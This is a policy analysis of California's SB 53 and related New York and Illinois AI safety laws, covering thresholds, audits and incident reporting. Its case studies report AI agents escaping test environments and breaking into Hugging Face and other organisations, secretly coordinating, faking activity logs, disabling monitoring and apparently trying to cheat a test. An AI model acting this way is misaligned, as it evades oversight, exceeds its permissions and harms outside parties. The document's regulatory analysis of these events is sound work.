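Chance alone could easily produce a gap that small. The simulated network may have separated the two models more clearly, and OpenAI's leaders also weighed other evidence. But a company that wanted to avoid the High label might have found a defensible way to interpret the same numbers as falling short of it. A count of training operations can't be reinterpreted that way, although it may not be public, as with GPT-5.

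### A dispute over what OpenAI had promised

Within a week of GPT-5.3-Codex's release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026) reported the argument for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The framework required special safeguards for models with High cyber capability, to stop them from deceiving their developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before release.

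OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards were necessary only when High cyber capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that ability, according to OpenAI. The company conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the report it published with the model. It also said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

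The disagreement concerned both the framework's wording and the evidence of the model's autonomy. Nathan Calvin did not find the wording ambiguous, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have settled any ambiguity before the release. On the evidence, OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently.

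OpenAI's explanation could be right, but SB 53 gives outsiders no good way to check. They can't see the company's internal judgement on autonomy, and OpenAI wrote the rule it is accused of breaking. In ordinary contract disputes, courts often read an ambiguous clause against the side that wrote it, but it is unknown whether they would do the same for a framework under SB 53. The law obliged OpenAI to publish a modified framework with a justification within 30 days if its clarification changed what the framework required, but not if it only explained the existing text.

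OpenAI may also have had a defence that, in Fortune's account, neither side raised. Epoch AI estimates that the original GPT-5 used too little compute for the framework duty to apply. If the same was true of GPT-5.3-Codex, the state might have to argue that OpenAI was bound because it had chosen to apply its framework more widely than the law required.

California's Attorney General would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. He said a company only has to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

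### Who decides that a model is Critical

Developers' ratings of their own models came to matter more in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into another AI company's systems. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High, and the other was a stronger unreleased model. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models...* (2026) describes the argument that followed over whether the models had reached Critical.

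OpenAI's framework applies that label to a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems. The label also covers a model that can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. OpenAI had pledged to "halt further development" at that level until it had specified safeguards and security standards for it. Calvin and Johnston both thought the July models fitted the description. But Johnston acknowledged some doubt, because the threshold refers to flaws "of all severity levels" and the models may not have used the most severe kinds. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's specific questions about the label and said it was carrying out a review.

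Since January, SB 53 has required large developers to have a framework and comply with it. Fortune's article calls the Preparedness Framework voluntary, which is now true only of its contents.

The July models had also reportedly worked on their own for days, so it was hard for OpenAI to repeat its February argument that long-range autonomy was missing. Johnston asked where the extra safeguards were.

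OpenAI eventually applied the Critical label to a different model, GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026), it said it could not rule out that the unreleased model had reached that level, and it paused internal Astra work that did not meet stronger controls. In February, the same degree of doubt had been enough for OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High. It named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), and began releasing it to selected customers two days later. Only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

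A supporter of SB 53 could fairly count this as a success. OpenAI gave its flagship product the worst label in its framework, interrupted some of its work and withheld the most dangerous features from the public. A rule based on a count of operations would not have led it to do any of that. The weakness is that OpenAI also decided when Astra became Critical, what safeguards that called for and whether it had them. It had pledged to halt until it had specified suitable safeguards, a condition that a company can meet by its own decision.

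The state gets very little of the evidence behind such decisions. Developers send it summaries of risks from internal use, and can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety if they explain why and keep the full version for five years. The company itself may not have a complete picture, so a model could cross a threshold without anyone noticing. *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), from a group of state attorneys general, quotes an account of simultaneous evaluations that produced so much data that employees sometimes struggled to keep up.

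### Changing the rule

SB 53 requires a large developer to review its framework at least once a year. If the developer makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It doesn't need the state's consent, and the law sets no standard for the justification. As the law is written, a company could raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model on 2 March that would have crossed the old threshold, and publish its reasons at the end of the month. The summary it published on 2 March would have to be truthful, which might well reveal the change.

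Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new policy the company would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to justify this. In December 2025 the company had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law, and had said that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The act binds a developer to its frontier AI framework, not to its other safety promises. Keeping two documents lets a company be more ambitious in the one the state can't enforce, but the public may be paying attention to that one rather than the binding one.

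A serious argument for Anthropic's change is that if one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the rivals will build the stronger models. But this is also an argument against leaving thresholds to companies, because each has a reason to loosen its rule if it thinks the others will. A threshold in a statute would restrain all of them at once, at least within the state's reach. SB 1047's ban on release had this advantage, although its term "unreasonable risk" was vague.

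As a compromise, California could let developers design their own tests but set a minimum for every framework. For instance, each framework could be required to include a level of cyber capability at which release stops until an outsider has checked the safeguards. SB 53 sets no such minimum. The Legislature found that collective safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but no section of the act requires due care.

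### Outside auditors

The remedy legislators have turned to most often is outside checks on developers. The July 2025 version of SB 53 from the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection would have required yearly audits of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The committee set the start date at 2030 to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits, and neither does New York's.

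Illinois's SB 315 requires each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year, which Davis Wright Tremaine regards as the most important difference between the three laws. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, if that is later. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result.

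The auditor is entitled to see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require it to read them on site and take no copies. In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material departures and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A developer that fails to have an audit or follow the framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

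An audit like this would have helped in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, because an outside auditor would have seen OpenAI's evidence on autonomy and had to say in a signed report whether the release complied with the company's framework. It would have helped less with a weak threshold. The auditor checks compliance with Illinois's rules on frameworks, reports and truthful statements, not whether the developer's threshold is sensible, and the law does not require the auditor to test a model, so a developer with an undemanding framework could get a clean report every year.

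Illinois officials may not see much more than the public does. The developer sends the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency a redacted report, and the clause that gives them access on request also permits redactions. But another clause exempts unredacted reports that they hold from freedom of information requests, so the drafters must have expected the state to have some. Companies will probably use much the same framework in every state, so a published Illinois audit that found a breach could also help California's Attorney General bring a case.

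California instead began by regulating auditors. On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two bills that do so without requiring anyone to hire them. The first, *SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026), gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven skill in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider their expertise and conflicts of interest, set out procedures for suspending or removing them, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

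The law does not require any developer to engage such an organisation or undergo an audit (section 8898.4). The benefit of doing so is modest, because if somebody sues a developer over harm from its model, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case.

The second bill, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the registry and refer the matter to the Attorney General. The legislature weakened the rules on independence before passing the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final version bars them only from seeking or accepting such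 a job while they are taking part in the audit. On the digest's wording, an auditor could apply for a job with the company the day after finishing.

These laws make most sense as preparation for compulsory audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit". In California, though, the developers who most need an audit can decline one until the legislature requires it.

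Auditors may find it hard to be independent even with good rules. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated the behaviour of OpenAI's agents after the July intrusion. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press article on the website of Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the work used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. METR also used a model from the same family as those that took part in the attack. Neither fact shows that METR's findings were wrong, but an auditor that needs the company's money or AI to read the evidence is not independent in the way that an accountant is.

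Qualified people are scarce too. Of the people who worked on Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic and Dean Ball has joined OpenAI. Michael Chen went to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the developers' risk summaries.

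## Incidents as triggers, and the unauthorised intrusions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This was the first prominent test of California's incident trigger, the rule for which events developers must report to the state. State officials concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the intrusion.

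### What developers must report

SB 1047, in the copy archived by AGORA, listed four kinds of event:

- a model acting by itself in ways that no user requested
- the theft, escape, misuse or accidental release of a model's weights
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls
- unauthorised use of a model to cause or materially enable critical harm

The developer would have had to report such an event only if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. A coding agent that deleted the wrong file would have acted without a request, but the developer would almost certainly not have had to report it. The 72-hour deadline ran from when the developer learned of the incident, or learned enough to form a reasonable belief that one had happened, so a company could not have waited to finish an internal investigation before reporting.

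SB 53 also has four kinds of event, according to AGORA's copy, but they are much narrower:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or the alteration or removal of those weights, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a frontier model, if it causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it

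If a thief copied a frontier model's weights and sold them to a hostile government, SB 1047 would probably have required the developer to tell the Attorney General within three days. SB 53 requires the developer to report the theft only once somebody is hurt as a result, and by then the buyer may have had the model for months.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that SB 53 does not define "discover". A company might therefore start counting from the first suspicious log entry or, if it is less cautious, from the day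 its investigators finish.

New York's RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025, had nearly the same list of reportable incidents as SB 1047 and the same 72-hour reporting deadline. The main difference was that under RAISE an event had to provide demonstrable evidence of an increased risk, whereas under SB 1047 it had to increase the risk. If a model escapes from a test and its developer stops it within a minute, the escape has hardly made a catastrophe more likely, but it may show that one was already more likely than the developer thought. The 2026 amendment replaced New York's list with California's definitions and kept the 72-hour deadline, so New York will require faster reports than California about the same few events.

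### How SB 53's list became shorter

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 had a much longer list of reportable incidents. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, any unauthorised access to a model's weights would have been reportable, whether or not anyone was hurt. Loss of control would have been reportable if it damaged "rights in money or property", with no minimum sum.

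| Event | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to weights | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Loss of control | If it causes death, injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| Deceiving the developer | Unless an evaluation was designed to elicit it | Same exception, and only if it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk |
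| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Reportable | Reportable, under a narrower definition of the risk |

By September, the bill's author had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The committee noted that some incident categories now covered only events that "actually result in harm". Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

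The change fits poorly with the legislature's reasons for wanting reports. Finding (m) of SB 53 says that timely reporting keeps public authorities informed of "ongoing and emerging risks" and lets the government respond if dangerous capabilities appear. Apart from the deception clause, every event on the enacted list involves a death, an injury or a catastrophe, but an emerging risk will usually cause less serious events first.

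### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking ability, with reduced safeguards, in an environment that should have been cut off from the internet. The agents got out through a software flaw and broke into Hugging Face. They were active inside its systems for roughly two and a half days, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced its part on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

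The known damage was small. Hugging Face said the agents had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with hacking tests, and that it had found no impact on other customer-facing models or datasets. In a longer account on 26 August, OpenAI said an internal research model was mainly responsible and called the breach a "warning shot".

METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, published their own findings in late August. According to Mission Local's summary, about 1,200 agents found a message board where agents were secretly leaving notes for one another, and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs. The investigators had agreed to look only at the period from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the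 company had responded. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but provides little evidence about whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

### Applying SB 53

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The quoted statements do not address the law's four clauses individually, but three are fairly easy to apply.

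The clause on model weights does not fit, because no account describes anyone stealing or altering the weights, or being injured as a result.

The intrusions meet only part of the definition of catastrophic risk. The agents carried out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, which matches two items in the definition. But it also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and the loss of control over five datasets falls far short of that.

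The loss-of-control clause describes the event well, but it too requires death or bodily injury. The July 2025 draft would probably have covered the intrusion, because Hugging Face must have spent money on investigating it and securing its systems, and a court could well have treated that cost as damage to the company's rights in money or property.

The state's reading is open to serious doubt only on the deception clause. Faking activity logs looks like a deceptive technique, and it would naturally defeat monitoring. The statute excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour in question is deceiving the developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mission Local describes SB 53 as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation", which would settle the question in OpenAI's favour, but the statute's exception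 is narrower than that. The exception is presumably so narrow because a developer that sets a hacking puzzle and gets forged logs has learned something it was not testing for.

OpenAI could reply that it had deliberately reduced the safeguards to see the full extent of its models' hacking skills, and that getting round controls is one of those skills. This reply is more convincing about the escape than about the logs, because the agents were supposed to attack the test's targets, which did not include OpenAI's own monitoring.

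The clause also requires the deception to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk, but SB 53 does not specify the baseline. If the baseline is what OpenAI believed before the test, hundreds of agents cooperating on an attack and hiding the evidence could well amount to a material increase. OpenAI might answer that it had already rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as High in cybersecurity, so the attack only confirmed a known danger. That answer would be uncomfortable for OpenAI because it implies that the company knew of the danger when the test began.

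METR had not yet published its findings about the logs when Snow spoke, so his office may have reached its view without them. OpenAI would have a separate defence if the models took no more than 10^26 operations to train, because the duty to report covers only frontier models. It has not disclosed how many operations the training took.

A later episode may fit the deception clause better. According to the Associated Press's account of a legal complaint by California, OpenAI reported in early October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If those agents were doing ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The public can't find out whether OpenAI filed an incident report, because SB 53 exempts these reports from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised totals,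 starting in 2027.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that no frontier company had met SB 53's reporting thresholds when the law passed. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with it. A rule that no current company could trigger was perhaps defensible in 2025 as preparation for stronger models, but it left the state without a working incident trigger when those models arrived.

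### What the other texts would have required

Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the July incident, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill". The bill never took effect and no court has interpreted it, but his reading is persuasive for its reporting requirement. The agents did something that no user had requested, and the test environment's failure to contain them was a critical failure of technical controls.

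The harder requirement is that the incident "demonstrably increases the risk" of critical harm. For several days, agents with advanced hacking skills and stolen credentials were loose on the internet, and a serious attack on something more important than Hugging Face was surely more likely during that time. The incident would therefore meet the requirement, though a sceptic could say that the break-in revealed a risk without adding to it. OpenAI would then have had to report it to the Attorney General within 72 hours, provided that at least one of the models met the bill's compute and cost tests.

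It is less clear that SB 1047 would have prevented the intrusion. Its ban on using a dangerous model did not apply to use "exclusively related to the training or reasonable evaluation" of the model. OpenAI was evaluating its models, so the state would have had to argue that a hacking test with reduced safeguards in a poorly isolated environment was not a reasonable evaluation. The state would have had a stronger case under the duties that began before training. These would have required OpenAI to have cybersecurity protections suited to the model's risks, to be able to shut the model down promptly, and to take reasonable care to keep it from posing an unreasonable risk.

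Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, argues that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and made companies do more to prevent such losses of control. Auditors might have noticed weak monitoring, but would have been less likely to find the flaw that let the agents out, because it was previously unknown.

Representatives Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna told Mission Local that they did not regret opposing SB 1047, and Khanna said that regulation belonged at the federal level. Newsom's office said that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The law does require the Department of Technology to review the definitions that decide which developers are covered every year, but it does not require a review of the list of critical safety incidents.

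The original RAISE Act fits the July events at least as well as SB 1047 does, because the intrusion was plainly evidence of an increased risk, even if it did not itself increase the risk. The amended act would give the same result as SB 53, but sooner. Neither version was in force in July 2026.

### No human intent, and no deployment

In August, OpenAI wrote that highly capable agents could now "take dangerous actions that no human directed" (quoted in Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). No published account suggests that anyone at the company wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. A law that applied only when a person intended an intrusion would therefore not have covered this one.

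A law can also depend on what a person knew or should have foreseen, and such a law might have applied. Attorney General Rob Bonta, who sued OpenAI on 16 November, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because the company chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. An attack can be foreseeable even if nobody directed it. A man who lets a fierce dog run loose may be liable when it bites someone, even though he didn't direct it to.

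Investigators disagree about the agents' motive. Hugging Face's investigators believed that the agents were looking for material that would help them cheat on the test. METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), thought the attack had more to do with learning how the scoring worked. A reporting rule based on unauthorised access would have avoided this dispute, whereas one based on motive would have left the developer arguing about it while the deadline passed.

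A law that applied according to the context in which a model is deployed, as Newsom preferred in his veto message, would also have missed the intrusion, unless it counted the developer's own laboratory as a high-risk environment. The agents were in a laboratory test that involved no customers and no decisions about members of the public. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 Sol, so the common description of the intrusion as happening before deployment is correct only for the unreleased research model. A regulator could have approved every commercial use of GPT-5.6 Sol and still learned nothing about the test.

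SB 53 has no general exemption for events before release. Finding (i) describes incident reporting as a way to monitor "post-deployment impacts", but the definition of catastrophic risk also covers development and storage, and the state's reporting form must cover whether an incident involved internal use. The law did not apply to the July intrusion because the harm was too small. However, it defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, so a new model that misbehaves halfway through a run of that size may not count as one yet.

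Anthropic's disclosures in July support the same two points, with a qualification. The company said its Claude models had broken out of test environments and into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the tests were misconfigured, that the breaches dated back to April, and that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal one. Again, nobody seems to have wanted the intrusions, and they happened during tests. But a misconfigured test is a human mistake, so a rule based on negligence could apply to Anthropic even though one based on intent could not. Meta has disclosed similar incidents, and Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover either company's.

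### The lawsuit without SB 53

Bonta's complaint shows how the state can act when its AI law doesn't apply. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of violating California's Unfair Competition Law, including by making deceptive promises about safety. Press accounts of the complaint mention no claim under SB 53. That is consistent with the emergency office's reading of the law, although a prosecutor may have other reasons to prefer older, better-tested statutes.

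California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents by the time of the lawsuit. The higher figure is not a count of successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

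The state wants a court order requiring better monitoring and secure testing environments, along with civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. Under SB 53, a single failure to report could cost OpenAI up to $1 million, and an earlier draft of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The court order therefore matters more than the penalties, and the information the state has gained may too. California learned about most of the 80 incidents by investigating a company that was already in the news, and a reporting rule would give it similar information about companies that haven't attracted such attention.

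### Proposals to change the trigger

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that OpenAI was the first major developer to ask for changes to SB 53. On 21 August the company asked the state to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, to detect "potential serious incidents". It also wanted stronger cybersecurity rules throughout development, so that models could not get round a company's internal controls.

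Several news reports treated this as a reversal. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* (2026) calls it a change of emphasis, because OpenAI's letter to Newsom in August 2025 argued for aligning state rules with federal and international ones and did not name SB 53.

According to Constantin, OpenAI defined a serious incident as one in which a model could both get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. This definition closely fits the Hugging Face intrusion but poorly fits several other episodes. One came to light in September, when Reuters linked OpenAI to agents that had hijacked a German website in May. In another, on 20 September, an agent escaped during a training run and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued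 for two more hours.

| Episode in 2026 | SB 53 as enacted | SB 53, July 2025 draft | OpenAI's definition | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | No, according to the state | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| Hijacking of a German website | Probably not | Probably, if it cost the owner money | Only if it put confidential information at risk | Arguable |
| Agent reaches an outside chatbot during training | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Arguable |
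| Internal agents disable monitoring | Only if deceptive and a sign of materially increased catastrophic risk | Probably, if deceptive | No | Arguable |

The table assumes that each model was large enough for the law to cover it. OpenAI's definition also has a different purpose from the others. In the published wording, the company asked for a duty to monitor but not for a duty to report the findings to the state. An amendment that used only those words could leave the emergency office as uninformed as before.

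In early September, Wiener and the sponsors of the New York and Illinois laws, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech, issued a joint statement. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they asked the leading companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework, verified by third parties. The statement did not propose an amendment. The lawmakers said the framework would not replace government action, but that the technology was likely to move faster than governments could.

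Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought forward by about a year some deadlines in California's two new laws on AI auditors and convened experts to recommend changes to the state's safety laws, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. In November the experts recommended that developers report a wider range of incidents, and report critical ones within 48 hours instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters. They also recommended extending whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, some of whom may know about incidents that a company has decided not to report.

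The wider range of reportable events matters far more than the shorter deadline. OpenAI announced the July incident on 21 July. If it had discovered the incident by then, a 15-day deadline would have expired by 5 August and a 48-hour deadline by 23 July. But a shorter deadline for the same four events would have changed nothing, because OpenAI had no duty to report the incident.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report by Ziosi and others, came out eight days before the experts' recommendations. It says that California needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and it predicts that such incidents will become more frequent and more consequential. It also raises the question of how officials should sort incident reports by importance.

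Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law. Wiener will not be in the legislature to write the bill, because voters elected him to Congress in November.

### The cost of a lower threshold

The emergency office's warning about making every incident reportable should be taken seriously. If a report were required whenever a model did something that no user requested, every coding assistant that edited the wrong file would have to be reported. Officials would receive thousands of reports and might overlook the important ones. Even under a sensible rule, some incidents would be hard to count. The July attack, for example, could be one incident or 700.

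Reading the reports would take a modest amount of staff time at any plausible threshold for serious incidents. Suppose five developers each filed 100 reports a year, somewhat more than the total OpenAI has admitted to. The state would receive about ten a week. At two hours each, sorting them would take 1,000 hours a year, or about half of one employee's time. The few that needed a real investigation would take much longer, but those are the reports the state should want to receive.

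The burden on developers would be larger, because they would have to investigate each event and describe it to the government, sometimes before the flaw that caused it was fixed. A collection of such reports would be valuable to a hacker. SB 53 already restricts the release of reports and tells officials to weigh security before passing them on, but the reports could still be stolen from a government database.

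A high reporting threshold deprives the state of early warning. Anthropic's breaches went back to April, and OpenAI noticed irregular activity in May. Published accounts don't establish when either company understood what had happened, so it is unclear how early a report would have reached the state. But a rule that required companies to report once they reasonably believed an incident had occurred might have given officials some weeks' notice before July. Officials would also have needed a way to act on that notice, because SB 53 lets them forward incident reports to other parts of government but has no provision for warning other developers.

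If a duty begins only when a company discovers an incident, the company can also avoid that duty by not looking for incidents. According to NPR, OpenAI admitted after the July attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers thought important. The monitoring that OpenAI proposed would help, but it would work best with a wider duty to report, because otherwise companies would know more and the state would not. Lowering the reporting threshold without this monitoring would put the heaviest burden on the companies that look most carefully for incidents.

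The AI Central newsletter article *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* objects to the whole approach. It quotes the security researcher Dan Guido, who called the July episode "a containment failure with the safeties turned off", and argues that incident reporting, audits and similar remedies don't address how companies isolate their tests. It also warns that large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than developers of open models. The engineering criticism is fair, because a report can't repair a test environment, but it is weaker as an argument against reporting, since engineers learn which designs fail partly from records of failures. Costs for small developers depend on the coverage trigger, and California could require the fuller reports only from large frontier developers.

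California could also avoid much of the argument about severity by using a reporting trigger that doesn't depend on the amount of damage. The law could require developers to report within 72 hours any case in which their agents gained unauthorised access to somebody else's computer system, or disabled the developer's monitoring outside a test of that behaviour. Less serious losses of control could go into the risk summaries that large developers already send to the emergency office. Engineers can usually establish whether an agent entered a system without permission long before anyone can estimate the loss. The office would have to accept some reports of harmless intrusions in order to hear about the harmful ones.
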